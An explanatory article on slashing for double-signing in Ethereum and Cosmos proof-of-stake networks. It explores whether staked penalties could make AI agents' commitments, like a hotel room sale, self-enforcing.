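# Slashing for double-signing in proof-of-stake blockchains as a model for penalizing AI agents that make conflicting commitments

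## What is equivocation, and why would a stake discourage it?

Slashing is a penalty in proof-of-stake blockchains. To vote on which transactions the blockchain records, participants must first lock up money, called a stake. They lose some or all of it if someone proves they broke one of a few precise rules. The central rule forbids equivocation, which means signing two conflicting statements where the rules allow only one. Ethereum and the Cosmos family of networks work this way. The idea is appealing for AI agents, programs that negotiate and buy on someone's behalf, because they could promise the same thing to two parties within the same second. Whether it would work for them depends on why it works for blockchains.

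### Signatures and ledgers

A digital signature scheme gives each participant two linked numbers, a secret private key and a public key that everyone may know. The owner combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce one that passes the check. Roughgarden's (2021) lecture notes, *The Partially Synchronous Model, 33%, and the CAP Principle*, state the usual assumption of a "public key infrastructure", which means that secure signature schemes exist and all participants know each other's public keys from the start.

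People can therefore check a signed statement even when they receive it secondhand. If Alice signs a statement and Bob passes it to Carol, Carol can check the signature herself instead of taking Bob's word for what Alice said. But the signature identifies only a key, not the person or machine using it. Signatures made by a thief, or by a second computer running on a copy of the key, look just like the owner's.

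A blockchain is an append-only ledger, a list of transactions that participants can add to but not remove from. The transactions are grouped into blocks. Each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old block would break every later link. A block's position in the chain is its height. Sometimes two different blocks follow the same parent block. This is called a fork, and the network then has to settle on one branch.

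Someone who can make the network settle on one block and then on a conflicting one can spend the same money twice. *Slasher* (2014), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes the attack. The attacker pays a merchant in one block, waits for the network to confirm it, collects the goods, and then backs a rival block that sends the same coins back to the attacker. If the rival branch wins, the payment to the merchant is erased.

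### Why a third of the votes is enough to break agreement

In a proof-of-stake network, validators vote on blocks. They sign their votes, and the network weights each vote by the validator's stake. In the designs relevant here, a block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake have signed votes for it. Nobody can reverse a final block unless validators with a large, known share of the stake break the rules.

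Roughgarden derives the two-thirds figure in two steps. Suppose up to *f* of *n* validators may be dishonest. Those *f* may never answer, so an honest validator cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* replies before it acts. But the *f* validators it has not heard from may be honest and on slow connections, in which case every dishonest validator is among those that replied. For the honest replies to form a majority, *f* must be less than half of *n* − *f*, which means *f* < *n*/3.

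Suppose there are 100 units of stake, and finalising a block requires votes from 67 of them. A network outage splits the honest validators into two groups with 33 units each, while dishonest validators with the remaining 34 can talk to both. The dishonest validators sign block X for one group and block Y for the other. Each group counts 33 + 34 = 67 votes, so each finalises a different block. If the dishonest validators had held only 33 units, with the 67 honest units split into 34 and 33, only one group could have reached 67.

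Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of byzantine agreement for n equals 3f* (2019) gives the general proof, which works the same way. A middle group behaves differently toward each of two outer groups, and neither outer group can tell that anything is wrong because messages between them are delayed. Nobody forges anything, so secure signatures do not raise the limit. The Cosmos documentation lists the same two conditions for an attack on its networks, which are control of more than a third of the voting power and a temporary split in the network. The split is necessary because validators constantly relay votes to one another, and a node that receives both conflicting votes has evidence of the equivocation.

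*On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* measures the damage equivocation does by comparing the usual limit on dishonest participants with the limit when every message goes to everybody, so that a dishonest participant has to tell everyone the same thing. In the second case, agreement is possible as long as fewer than half of the participants are dishonest. The paper also observes that equivocation always involves three parties, one who speaks inconsistently and two honest ones who hear different things.

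Two groups of 67 units out of 100 must overlap by at least 34 units, and everyone in the overlap signed both blocks. The signatures on two conflicting final blocks therefore identify the culprits, which slashing depends on. In *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, Buterin and Griffith (2017) proved a version of this that also covers votes at different heights. Under this property, which they called accountable safety, two conflicting blocks cannot both become final unless validators with at least a third of the deposits have broken a rule for which they can lose those deposits.

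### Equivocation, lies and broken promises

*Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!* (Ruffing, Kate and Schröder, 2015) proposes a way to penalise equivocation in any distributed system. It attaches every signed statement to a context, a label for which the signer may make only one statement. A signer equivocates by signing two different statements for the same context. On a blockchain, the context is typically a block height and a voting round. Cosmos checks that the two votes come from the same validator, at the same height, in the same round and of the same type, that they name different blocks, and that both signatures are valid. This check doesn't require knowing which block deserved the vote.

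A lie about a fact doesn't produce conflicting signatures. If a weather service signs a false statement that it rained in Lisbon on 3 May, there is only one signature, and disproving the statement requires evidence about the weather there. *Oracles, Bonds, and Attestation Chains*, by the Bitcoin developer Jeremy Rubin (2021), accepts this limit on bonds for oracles, which are services that sign facts about the outside world for use in financial contracts. Rubin wrote that a bond cannot directly punish an oracle for signing the wrong thing, only for changing its answer, which means an oracle that tells everybody the same lie keeps its money.

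Breaking a promise also differs from equivocation. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of AI agents that negotiate with each other, counts a breach when an agent publicly commits to something specific and its final action departs from that without a public change of plan. Proving such a breach requires a trustworthy record of the action to compare with the commitment. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with agents that promise users things they cannot deliver, where there may be no action to record. The two-signature check does not detect failures like these, which may well be more common than contradictory promises.

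### Nothing at stake

Proof of stake needs a penalty for equivocation because, without one, it rewards equivocation. Proof of work, the older system that Bitcoin uses, does not have this problem. Its participants, called miners, add blocks by using computing power, and when the chain forks, power used on branch A is not available for branch B. A miner can work on A, B or neither, and does best by backing whichever branch the others will back (Buterin, 2014, *On Stake*), so the network converges quickly.

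In a simple proof-of-stake system, a validator needs only a signature to vote. The fork has copied the ledger, so a validator's coins exist on both branches, and it can vote on both A and B. Buterin worked through the case of a validator with 1% of the stake, which a lottery on each branch picks to make a block 1% of the time. If it works only on A, it expects 0.01 A-coins per block. If it tries both branches, and discards the B block when it wins both lotteries at once, it expects 0.01 A-coins plus 0.0099 B-coins. The B-coins are worthless if B dies and valuable if B wins, and the validator gives up nothing to get them. Edgington (2026), in *Weak Subjectivity*, a chapter of his online book on Ethereum, counts this "nothing at stake" problem as one of two that proof of stake had to solve before anyone could rely on it.

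This weakens security because an attacker has to outweigh only the validators who vote for one branch out of principle, rather than the whole network. Large holders have some reason to resist, since a successful attack would reduce the value of their coins. But a small holder's vote has almost no effect on the outcome, so small holders face a standard public-goods problem and may as well sign every branch.

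Buterin's *Slasher* proposal, which gave slashing its name, chose the signers of each block using data from two thousand blocks earlier, so that a fork would have the same signers on both branches and the trick of discarding one block would no longer work. It also locked each signer's reward for about a thousand blocks. During that time, anyone who found two signatures by one address on different blocks at the same height could publish them, which cancelled the signer's reward and paid 33% of it to the finder.

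A withheld reward is a small threat because it can never exceed what the network was going to pay. The designers therefore moved on to security deposits, which can be many times larger than any reward, and "slashing conditions", programs that decide whether to destroy a deposit (Ethereum Foundation, 2016). Suppose that branch B has a 10% chance of winning and that a block pays 1 coin. Signing for B as well as A then adds 0.1 coins to the expected reward. If the validator has a deposit of 100 coins and the network catches only one double-signer in fifty, the expected loss is 2 coins, twenty times the gain. Ruffing and colleagues state the general condition that an attacker has no incentive to equivocate when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain.

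Another argument for slashing is that it makes conspiracies riskier to organize. A validator that wants to reverse a payment needs accomplices. Without slashing, it can look for them without penalty by signing two conflicting blocks and waiting to see who follows. With slashing, the first validator to try this gives the network evidence against itself. In *Too Late to Slash*, Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) describe this as the textbook case for slashing but dispute it, arguing that conspirators can find each other without signing any conflicting blocks.

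Slashing is also only one possible remedy. Adler, in *Slashing is Not Required to Solve Nothing-at-Stake*, proposes an alternative that he says gives exactly the same guarantees. Buterin discussed a scheme by Daniel Larimer meant to remove the profit from double-voting rather than penalize it, as slashing does.

### The four parts of the mechanism

Stripped of blockchain detail, the mechanism needs four things.

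1. A rule that allows one statement per context. A validator signs a great many votes, and two of them conflict only if a label marks them as answers to the same question.
2. A check that anyone can run. Buterin and Griffith dropped two earlier slashing conditions so that a violation would not depend on the state of the chain. The signed votes are enough.
3. Money that cannot leave before the evidence arrives. Otherwise a validator could withdraw its stake and then equivocate, or equivocate and withdraw before anyone noticed. Buterin and Griffith proposed a withdrawal delay of about four months. Cosmos calls the delay the unbonding period, and its documentation advises networks to accept only evidence younger than that, so that there is still a stake to take.
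4. Someone with a reason to report. *Slasher* offered the finder a third of the forfeited reward, and Casper a small "finder's fee". Such fees are awkward in practice, because whoever assembles the next block can copy a report and claim the fee. Ethereum pays only the validator whose block includes the evidence, and eth2book's *Slashing*, another of Edgington's chapters, says that volunteers have so far done the searching well enough. One is sufficient.

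Some existing systems have only some of these parts. Public append-only logs let people detect equivocation after the fact, as Ruffing and colleagues point out, but they hold no money, and the offender may be anonymous and have no reputation to lose. When all four parts are present, the protocol can take the stake without a human decision, which is called algorithmic slashing. In social slashing, people make that decision, for instance through a vote or a court.

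### The proposal for AI agents

Suppose an AI agent sells a hotel's last free room for the night of 3 June. The company that runs the agent locks a stake on a ledger, and the agent signs a commitment to give buyer X the room that night. The rule allows one such commitment per room and night. If the agent also signs a commitment to give buyer Y the room that night, anyone who holds both commitments can submit them, and the company loses the stake.

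A signature alone would not protect the buyers. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design for agents that trade on behalf of airlines and hotels, notes that a signed message does not establish that rooms or funds are still available, and that an agent that checks a balance first and reserves the money later can spend the same funds on two deals. The design prevents the double sale by tying each acceptance to the booking ledger. This is better than a penalty where it is possible, so a stake is for cases where X and Y have no shared booking system they both trust.

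Several existing proposals would have agents forfeit money for much more than contradiction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that contracts between agents carry automated penalties for breach. *AgentCity* (2026) would by default take an agent's full stake when a mission fails through the agent's fault. But someone has to establish the fault. *AgentCity* estimates that an automatic comparison of outputs catches a substituted result almost every time, but almost never catches output in the correct format with the wrong meaning, which even human reviewers catch only 70–90% of the time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) concludes that contracts for complex work will need an AI judge. Equivocation is an attractive place to start because cases like the double-sold room need no judge.

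*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends, among other controls, devices that let agents make enforceable promises. *The Agent Economy* (2026) explains that these are in demand because nobody can sue an AI agent or compel it to testify, so a program on the ledger has to serve as agreement, escrow and court. A buyer can often sue the operator, but that is slow, and the operator may be abroad or hard to identify. A promise is self-enforcing when its maker keeps it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. The hotel room promise would be self-enforcing if the second signature cost the operator more than the second sale brought in. X could then rely on being the only buyer without knowing anything about the operator's character. Strictly speaking, the promise still needs some outside enforcement, since the ledger has to take the money. The stake also enforces only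 the promise not to sell the room twice. If X arrives on 3 June and finds the room flooded, the operator keeps the stake because X has only one signature.

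## How does Ethereum prove and punish conflicting signatures?

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch of 6.4 minutes. The protocol picks one validator to propose a block in each slot. Every validator also votes once per epoch by signing a message called an attestation. Buterin writes in *Vitalik's Annotated Ethereum 2.0 Spec* that an attestation includes the block that the validator considers the newest on the chain (the head) and two more blocks, the source and the target.

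The source and the target are checkpoints, the blocks that open each epoch. Validators holding two thirds of the stake already support the source, and the target is a later checkpoint that the validator wants to add. A vote thus links one epoch to another. When the network runs smoothly, the link covers a single epoch, such as from 101 to 102.

### The three offences

The protocol slashes a validator that signs any of these pairs:

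1. Two different blocks for the same slot.
2. Two different attestations with the same target epoch (a double vote).
3. Two attestations, one of which has both an earlier source and a later target than the other (a surround vote).

The test for attestations takes two lines of code, which Prysmatic Labs, a maker of Ethereum software, reproduces in its copy of the specification. Call the source epochs *s*₁ and *s*₂ and the target epochs *t*₁ and *t*₂. The pair is slashable if the votes differ and *t*₁ = *t*₂, or if *s*₁ < *s*₂ and *t*₂ < *t*₁. A surround vote looks like this:

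```
epoch     100      101      102      103
vote 1              o------->o
vote 2     o------------------------->o
```

By signing vote 1, the validator treated checkpoint 101 as established, but vote 2 goes from 100 to 103 as if it were not. The order of the two votes does not matter. The rules do allow spans that merely overlap, such as 100 to 102 and 101 to 103, and two votes with the same source and different targets. A validator needs that freedom to try again after an epoch in which too few others voted.

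The double-vote rule fits the pattern of one statement per context, with the target epoch as the label. The surround rule doesn't, because it compares pairs of votes that conflict even though their targets differ. Anyone can still check it from the two signed messages alone. Catching an AI agent that rents out a hotel room for 1–5 June and again for 3–4 June would take a similar rule, unless the agent signed for each night separately.

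Edgington's chapter on slashing separates the offences by purpose. The rules against double and surround votes protect finality. The rule against proposing two blocks in one slot deals with the nothing-at-stake problem in the minutes before a block becomes final, when validators are still choosing between heads. An attacker who could sign freely in that period might keep honest validators split by showing different groups different messages. Voting for two different heads also counts as a double vote, even if the source and target are the same, because the two attestations differ. The penalty is the same for all of these offences.

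### Why it takes a third of the stake to finalize a contradiction

The two voting rules come from Casper FFG, the 2017 design by Buterin and Griffith, which *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) built into a full protocol for Ethereum. A supermajority link is one signed by validators with at least two thirds of the stake. A checkpoint becomes justified when a supermajority link leads to it from a justified checkpoint, and the first block counts as justified. A justified checkpoint becomes final when a supermajority link leads from it to the checkpoint of the next epoch. Two checkpoints conflict if neither descends from the other.

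The signers of each supermajority link hold two thirds of the stake, so the signers of any two such links overlap in at least a third of it. The proof shows that two conflicting final checkpoints always involve a pair of links that no validator may sign together.

Suppose checkpoint 101 on branch X is final. Then supermajorities signed both a link to it and the link from it to checkpoint 102. Suppose a checkpoint on branch Y also becomes final, at epoch 101 or later. A chain of justified checkpoints leads to it.

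- If that chain includes a checkpoint on branch Y at epoch 101 or 102, then two supermajority links point to different blocks in the same epoch. Everyone in the overlap has cast a double vote.
- If it includes neither, some link must jump over both epochs, from 100 to 103 for instance. Everyone who signed that link as well as the link from 101 to 102 has cast a surround vote, the one in the drawing.

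These are the only two possibilities, so validators who together hold at least a third of the stake have each signed two messages that prove they broke the rules. If the final checkpoint on Y is the earlier one, the same argument works with the branches swapped. *Combining GHOST and Casper* cites a version of the proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Buterin and Griffith also proved that as long as two thirds of the validators follow the protocol, they can always finalize a new checkpoint without anyone breaking a rule. They vote from the latest justified checkpoint to a target one epoch beyond any that anyone has voted for. No earlier vote has that target, and the new vote can't surround an earlier one, because the earlier vote's source would have to be a justified checkpoint later than the latest one. An honest validator therefore never has to choose between being slashed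 and letting the network stall.

The proof establishes only that validators with more than a third of the stake broke a rule. It does not establish that the protocol has slashed them, although *SoK* (2025), a survey of designs for faster finality, words the theorem as though that must already have happened. Slashing them requires someone to get the evidence into a block, and a coalition that controls the ledger may be able to keep it out.

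The overlap argument also assumes that both majorities come from the same set of validators, but validators join and leave. To handle this, Buterin and Griffith required each link to be signed by two thirds of the outgoing set and two thirds of the incoming set. Without that rule, two groups with no members in common could finalize conflicting checkpoints even though no validator had signed twice.

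Long network failures create another exception. If more than a third of the stake goes offline, no link can reach two thirds and finality stops. To recover, the protocol runs an "inactivity leak", which drains the stake of validators that don't vote until those that do hold two thirds of what remains. But if the network has split in half, the leak on each branch drains the stake of validators on the other. Eventually both groups reach two thirds and finalize conflicting checkpoints, though no validator has signed anything slashable. Each group still loses much of its stake on the branch where it was absent.

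### From the second signature to the withdrawal

Suppose an operator's validator has 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency) at stake. The main machine appears to have failed, so the operator starts a backup with a copy of the validator's key, but the main machine is still running. In epoch 5,000, both machines sign votes, but for different heads because they have received slightly different blocks.

Both votes travel across the network, where anybody can record them. To find a double vote, a monitoring program only has to check whether it has already stored a different vote by this validator for epoch 5,000. Surround votes are harder to find because the conflicting vote may be many epochs old, so the program has to keep a long history and compare the votes' spans.

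Whoever finds two conflicting attestations puts them into a message that Ethereum's specification calls an AttesterSlashing. Each attestation contains a vote, a list of the validators that cast it, and a signature. Ethereum merges the signatures of validators that voted identically, so a single message can be used to slash hundreds of validators, all those that appear on both lists. For a proposer that signed two conflicting blocks, the message contains the two signed block headers, which are short summaries of the blocks. Neither type of message includes information about motive.

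The finder broadcasts the message, and a validator whose turn it is to propose a block includes it. That proposer receives 1/4096 of the offender's effective balance (the part of the stake that counts for voting), or 0.0078 ETH for a balance of 32 ETH. Rated, a company that tracks validators' performance, explains in its guide *Slashing on Ethereum* that the reward is small so that people don't send false reports or spam for profit. The worry about false reports seems overdone, since no one can forge the second signature, though nodes do have to process and reject bad messages.

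Every node checks the evidence and applies the same penalties. The validator loses 1/4096 of its effective balance as an initial penalty, and the protocol puts it in the queue to leave. It must wait at least 8,192 epochs, about 36 days, to withdraw the rest. During that time the protocol penalizes it as if it had missed every vote, whatever its machine does.

At epoch 9,096, about 18 days later, the protocol applies the **correlation penalty**. It adds up all the stake slashed in the last 8,192 epochs, half of them before the offence and half after, so that the total includes the stake of accomplices slashed later. If there were many, the validator loses much more.

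The operator can withdraw the remaining balance at epoch 13,192 if the exit queue was short. The protocol can't slash the validator a second time.

Edgington objects that this sequence locks the stake for twice as long as the calculation needs. He reports Buterin's reason for the delay, that validators might otherwise get themselves slashed to escape an inactivity leak, but answers that they can leave voluntarily.

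Leaving voluntarily is much quicker. A validator remains slashable until it can withdraw, which is only about 27 hours after an ordinary exit, according to Edgington's *Annotated Specification*. The Casper paper had proposed four months. The exit queue can lengthen the wait, because *Electra -- The Beacon Chain*, the specification of Ethereum's current penalty rules, allows at most 256 ETH to leave per epoch. If 24 million ETH were at stake, as in 2023, a coalition with a third of it would need 139 days to leave. A lone validator can withdraw within two days if the queue is empty, and evidence found after that can't be used to slash it.

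### The formulas before and after Pectra

The Electra specification took effect in May 2025 as part of the Pectra upgrade. In the formulas below, *B* is the offender's effective balance, *S* is the total stake slashed in the 8,192-epoch window, and *T* is the total stake of active validators.

| | Before Pectra | Since Pectra |
|---|---|---|
| Initial penalty | *B*/32 | *B*/4096 |
| Reward to the proposer | *B*/512 | *B*/4096 |
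| Correlation penalty | *B* × min(3*S*, *T*)/*T*, rounded down to whole ETH | *B* × min(3*S*, *T*)/*T*, without that rounding |

With a factor of 3, the correlation penalty equals the whole balance once *S* reaches a third of *T*, the smallest share that can finalize a contradiction under Casper's theorem. Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the project's archive of design documents, gives the values at launch in 2020 as an initial penalty of 1/128 and a factor of 1. Under those values, a coalition with exactly a third of the stake would have lost only a third of its money to the correlation penalty. Two later upgrades raised the factor to 2 and then 3, and the initial penalty to 1/64 and then 1/32. The designers started with lower penalties to be lenient with operators while everyone was getting used to the system.

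The penalty for missed votes depends on the total stake. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (Mike Neuder and Barnabé Monnot, 2023) calculates it for a total of 24 million ETH. The base reward is then 413 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per epoch for each ETH staked, and an absent validator loses 40/64 of that amount. Over 8,192 epochs, a validator with 32 ETH loses 8,192 × 413 × 32 × 40/64 gwei, or about 0.068 ETH.

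With the same total stake, a 32 ETH validator's losses in ETH are:

| Stake slashed in the window | Initial penalty | Correlation penalty | Missed votes | Total now | Total before Pectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This validator only | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 0.068 | 0.08 | 1.07 |
| 1% of all stake | 0.008 | 0.96 | 0.068 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| One third of all stake | 0.008 | 32 | 0.068 | 32 | 32 |

In the last row the parts add up to more than 32, but a balance can't fall below zero.

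The old totals in the first two rows are identical because the protocol rounded correlation penalties down to a whole number of ETH. A penalty of 0.96 ETH became zero, and a 32 ETH validator paid one only when the protocol slashed at least 1/96 of all stake in the window. So before Pectra, an operator who made a mistake alone paid as much as a member of a group with 1% of the network. Under the current rules, the group member pays about 13 times as much. An operator who has 100 validators of 32 ETH slashed at once, in an accident like the mass slashing of September 2025, now pays an extra 0.013 ETH for each.

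A validator that offends alone now loses about 0.25% of its stake, mostly through penalties for missed votes. If its operator also proposes the block containing the evidence, the reward for doing so cancels the initial penalty. This leniency is reasonable for Ethereum because one validator's double vote cannot reverse anything. The penalty scales with the danger to finality, which arises only when many validators offend together.

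That makes the correlation penalty a poor model for an AI agent that sells the same hotel room twice. Because the agent acts alone, it would lose almost nothing under Ethereum's formula. Even for validators, a lone offence can be profitable. In 2023, a proposer signed two blocks and took far more from traders than it lost to the penalty. An agent's stake would have to depend on how much one double sale is worth.

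### Why researchers wanted a smaller initial penalty

Ethereum made the cut because validators could now be larger. Until the Pectra upgrade, no validator could have an effective balance above 32 ETH, so a company staking 32,000 ETH had to run a thousand validators, each sending its own votes. EIP-7251, one of the proposals in the upgrade, raised the limit to 2,048 ETH. According to the official discussion thread, *EIP-7251*, the change is meant to let large operators merge their validators and run fewer machines, and to let small ones earn compound rewards and stake amounts such as 40 ETH.

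Merging validators is voluntary, and the old penalty discouraged it. Neuder and Monnot calculated that a validator with 2,048 ETH would lose 64 ETH immediately on its first offence. An operator who split the same stake across 64 validators would lose that much only if all of them offended.

A participant in an earlier forum thread, *Increase the MAX_EFFECTIVE_BALANCE*, explained why this difference is real. A faulty setup usually gets a few validators slashed before monitoring software alerts the operator, who then shuts down the rest. In one case, a company lost fewer than a hundred of its thousands of validators, even though it took hours to notice the problem. With a single large validator, the first mistake exposes the whole stake to slashing.

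Neuder and Monnot proposed an initial penalty that is fixed or grows more slowly than the balance. In the discussion that followed, a reply to one commenter favoured dropping it altogether, since the network's security depends on the correlation penalty. Another commenter suggested slashing only 32 ETH of a large validator at a time. The reply was that attackers with a third of the stake must lose all of it, and a 32 ETH cap would let large validators keep most of theirs. Edgington had also argued for removing the initial penalty, saying it had only ever hurt small stakers who misconfigured their machines.

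Pectra cut the initial penalty to a token amount. A 2,048 ETH validator that offends alone now loses 0.5 ETH at first, about 4.3 ETH for missed votes and 0.5 ETH in correlation penalty. The total is about 5.4 ETH, compared with 68 ETH under the old rules. Pavel Iashin's analysis for the staking company P2P.org, *Max Effective Balance Increase Slashing Risks in Pectra*, also concluded that the cut would greatly reduce the total penalty.

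Neuder and Monnot also wanted the correlation penalty to grow with the square of the slashed share, as 9*BS*²/*T*². A validator would still lose its whole balance if one third of all stake were slashed, but at 1% a validator with 32 ETH would lose 0.03 ETH instead of 0.96. Pectra did not adopt this change, and the penalty still grows in proportion to the slashed share.

The cut's effect on deterrence depends on the offence. A coalition large enough to finalize conflicting blocks still loses its whole stake, but the penalty for anyone who can profit from equivocating alone fell by more than 90%.

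### Changes since Pectra

Ethereum's Fulu upgrade went live on 3 December 2025 (*Fulu -- Fork Logic*). It left the slashing offences and penalties unchanged (*Fulu -- The Beacon Chain*). The following upgrade, with the working name Gloas, had no activation date in Ethereum's list of specifications in June 2026. In August, Figment's *Glamsterdam*, a guide for institutional stakers, still described it as upcoming.

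The draft *Gloas -- The Beacon Chain* contains no new penalty formula, but it would stop the protocol from choosing slashed validators to propose blocks. At present, a slashed validator can still be chosen before its exit, and the slot is wasted because other nodes reject its block. Gloas would also let stake leave faster, at 1/32,768 of the total per epoch. With 24 million ETH staked, that is 732 ETH, nearly three times the current limit.

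A higher exit limit shortens the time in which a coalition's money is exposed, from 139 days to about 49 in the earlier example. It also reduces how long a backed-up exit queue can delay the correlation penalty. The Electra code applies this penalty 4,096 epochs before a slashed validator's withdrawal date, and slashed validators wait in the same exit queue as everyone else. The record of slashed stake covers only the latest 8,192 epochs, so a long queue can delay the penalty until earlier slashings no longer count toward it.

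Suppose the protocol slashed 8 million of 24 million ETH at once. At 256 ETH per epoch, only about the first 3 million ETH would reach the correlation penalty while the mass slashing was still on record. For validators further back in the exit queue, *S* would have dropped to roughly zero, and the penalty would be almost nothing. An inactivity leak might drain some of their stake while they waited. No slashing on that scale has ever tested the code. Under the Gloas limit, a third of the stake could leave in about 10,900 epochs, so the last offenders would face the penalty roughly 7,100 epochs after the slashing, while it was still on record, and would pay in full.

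## What do Cosmos and other networks do differently?

Ethereum's penalty grows with the total stake of the validators that offend at about the same time. Most Cosmos networks instead take a fixed share of stake, usually 5%, from every validator that double-signs, and ban it permanently. In their software, CometBFT runs the voting and collects the evidence, while an application on top of it keeps the account balances and carries out the punishment.

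### The fields of a duplicate vote

CometBFT's validators agree on one block at a time. At each height they vote in rounds, and each round has two types of vote, a prevote followed by a precommit. If a round ends without a decision, they start another. The evidence against a double-signer contains two of its votes, and Cosmos lists what a node checks before accepting them:

- **Validator.** Both votes come from the same address, which belonged to the validator set at that height.
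- **Height and round.** These must match. A validator may vote for block X in one round and block Y in a later one, so votes from different rounds prove nothing.
- **Type.** This must match too. A validator that prevotes for X and then precommits to no block, because too few others supported X, has followed the rules.
- **Block.** The two votes must differ here. One of them may be a vote for no block at all, so voting for X and also voting to skip the round counts as equivocation.
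- **Signatures.** Both must be valid, and each covers a chain identifier, the network's name. Otherwise anyone could frame an operator who uses one key on two networks, by pairing a vote from each.

The height, round, type and chain identifier form the context. The evidence also includes the validator's voting power, the total voting power and the time. These three entries are unsigned, but each node can check them against its own records and correct them.

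A node that finds a valid pair of conflicting votes sends it to its neighbours every 10 seconds until the evidence appears in a block or expires. Evidence goes into blocks ahead of ordinary transactions, but a size limit stops a validator that has already lost its stake from flooding the network with more evidence against itself. The other nodes check the evidence before they vote for the block and ignore any pair from an earlier block. CometBFT then tells the application which validator offended, how, and when, but does not pass on the signatures.

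The application can also accept evidence of other offences. According to Cosmos' *x/evidence* manual, a network can register new types of evidence, each with a program that checks it and sets the punishment. A network could add a type for evidence that someone sold the same hotel room twice, without changing CometBFT.

### Five percent and a permanent ban

Each network sets its own penalty. Cosmos' manual *x/slashing* gives an example of 5% for double-signing and 1% for long absence. *ADR 013* (2023), a Cosmos design document, gives 5% as the double-signing penalty on the Cosmos Hub, the first Cosmos network. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) lists the same figure.

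Much of that money may belong to delegators, who assign their coins to a validator in return for a share of its rewards. If a validator has 1,000,000 ATOM (the Hub's currency) behind it, the penalty is 50,000 ATOM, and a delegator with 200 ATOM loses 10. The penalty is meant to fall on the coins that backed the offence, so delegators who began to withdraw after it still pay, while those who began earlier do not. Someone who delegates after the offence but before the evidence arrives also pays, because the software reduces the value of every share in the validator, which is simpler than working out each delegator's part.

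The validator also goes to "jail", which means it can no longer vote. A validator jailed for being offline too long can apply to return, but one that double-signed is "tombstoned" and can never return. Its operator may start a new validator with new keys, but then has to win the delegators back.

Tombstoning, which permanently bans a validator, simplified record-keeping. A misconfigured signing device may double-sign many blocks before anyone notices, and the designers wanted to punish such a run of offences only once. Under an earlier design, a validator could leave jail after two days, and each return started a new period with its own maximum penalty. Evidence can arrive weeks after an offence, so with a three-week unbonding period, the software might have had to track 11 periods per validator and assign late evidence to the right one. A permanent ban leaves only one period to track.

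The drawback is that an attacker that has double-signed once can keep doing so without further penalty until the evidence reaches a block. The penalty also doesn't rise when validators conspire. If validators with a third of the stake double-signed to finalize two conflicting blocks, they would lose 5% of their stake under the usual setting, whereas Ethereum's penalty is designed to take all of it. However, a lone offender loses about twenty times as large a share of its stake on the Hub as on Ethereum.

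### How long evidence should last

CometBFT ignores evidence that is too old. Each network sets one age limit in blocks and another in time, and evidence expires only when it has passed both. In 2023, the Cosmos Hub's limits were 1,000,000 blocks and two days. A million blocks take about 70 days at six seconds each, so the two-day limit had no effect, and evidence stayed valid for longer than the Hub's 21-day unbonding period.

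If evidence expires before the unbonding period ends, an offender can escape slashing while the network still holds its stake. *ASA-2024-004* (2024), a CometBFT security advisory, warned that the software's default limits on the age of evidence could allow this. Suppose a network has an unbonding period of 21 days, a block every six seconds, and evidence limits of 100,000 blocks and 2 days. Evidence expires once both limits have passed, which takes about a week. A validator that double-signs and immediately starts withdrawing its stake can't be slashed from the eighth day, although the stake stays locked for two more weeks.

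An attacker can exploit the gap because it chooses who sees the second signature. It might show that signature only to a light client that is rarely online. Light clients are programs that check block headers without processing the transactions. The advisory rated the problem low severity and recommended that networks set both limits longer than their unbonding period. Networks that start producing blocks faster also have to recheck the block limit, since at one block per second even a million blocks last less than 12 days.

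CometBFT's documentation gives the opposite advice, to keep the age limit for evidence below the unbonding period. Ideally, both periods would end at the same time. When they can't, the advisory's advice seems safer, because an attacker can avoid the penalty by waiting if evidence expires before the stake is released. Evidence that remains valid after the stake is withdrawn is often merely useless, though it can shift the penalty onto delegators who stayed.

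### Forgetting a lock

Some attacks produce no pair of votes that CometBFT would accept as evidence. A validator that precommits to block X becomes locked on it. In later rounds it may prevote for another block, Y, only if it has since seen two thirds of the voting power prevote for Y. In an "amnesia" attack, validators break this rule, as if they had forgotten the lock.

Suppose dishonest validators hold 34 of 100 units of voting power, and an outage splits the honest ones into two groups of 33. The dishonest validators vote with one group to finalize block X, then vote with the other group in a later round to finalize block Y. Each block gets 67 votes, but no validator has voted twice in the same round. An honest validator could have signed the same two votes if it had seen enough prevotes for Y in between. To convict the dishonest validators, someone would have to show that they had not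 seen those prevotes.

A CometBFT vote doesn't name the round that justified it. The network could ask an accused validator to produce the prevotes that released it from its lock, but that would require a hearing with a deadline for the defence, which is much more complicated than comparing two signatures. Cosmos' *ADR 005* (2023) notes that CometBFT ignores amnesia attacks. Ethereum avoids the problem by making every vote name its source checkpoint, so a validator that disregards an earlier vote in this way casts a surround vote.

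Other faults are harder still to prove. *Preventing intersubjective faults in ICS*, a post on the Cosmos forum, observes that a program on the ledger can detect a wrongly executed transaction only with advanced cryptography, and can't detect censorship or false reports about the outside world. The post also explains that equivocation deserves a penalty more than most faults do because anyone who runs a full node, which checks every transaction, can see that a block breaks the rules, but can't immediately see that the same validators have signed a different block for someone else.

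### The Neutron vote

Under Interchain Security, the Cosmos Hub's validators also run other networks, known as consumer chains, and the same stake on the Hub secures both. When a validator double-signs on a consumer chain, the evidence is on that chain, but the validator's stake is on the Hub.

*Slashing updates in replicated security*, another forum post, describes the original plan, in which the consumer chain would report offences to the Hub. But a malicious consumer chain could have reported innocent validators, and the Hub would have slashed them without seeing any evidence. Cosmos' *ADR 003* (2023) therefore moved the decision to a vote by the Hub's coin holders, a form of social slashing. One drawback was that Noble, a network for issuing assets, paused its plans to join because of concerns about slashing, as the crypto news site Blockworks reported.

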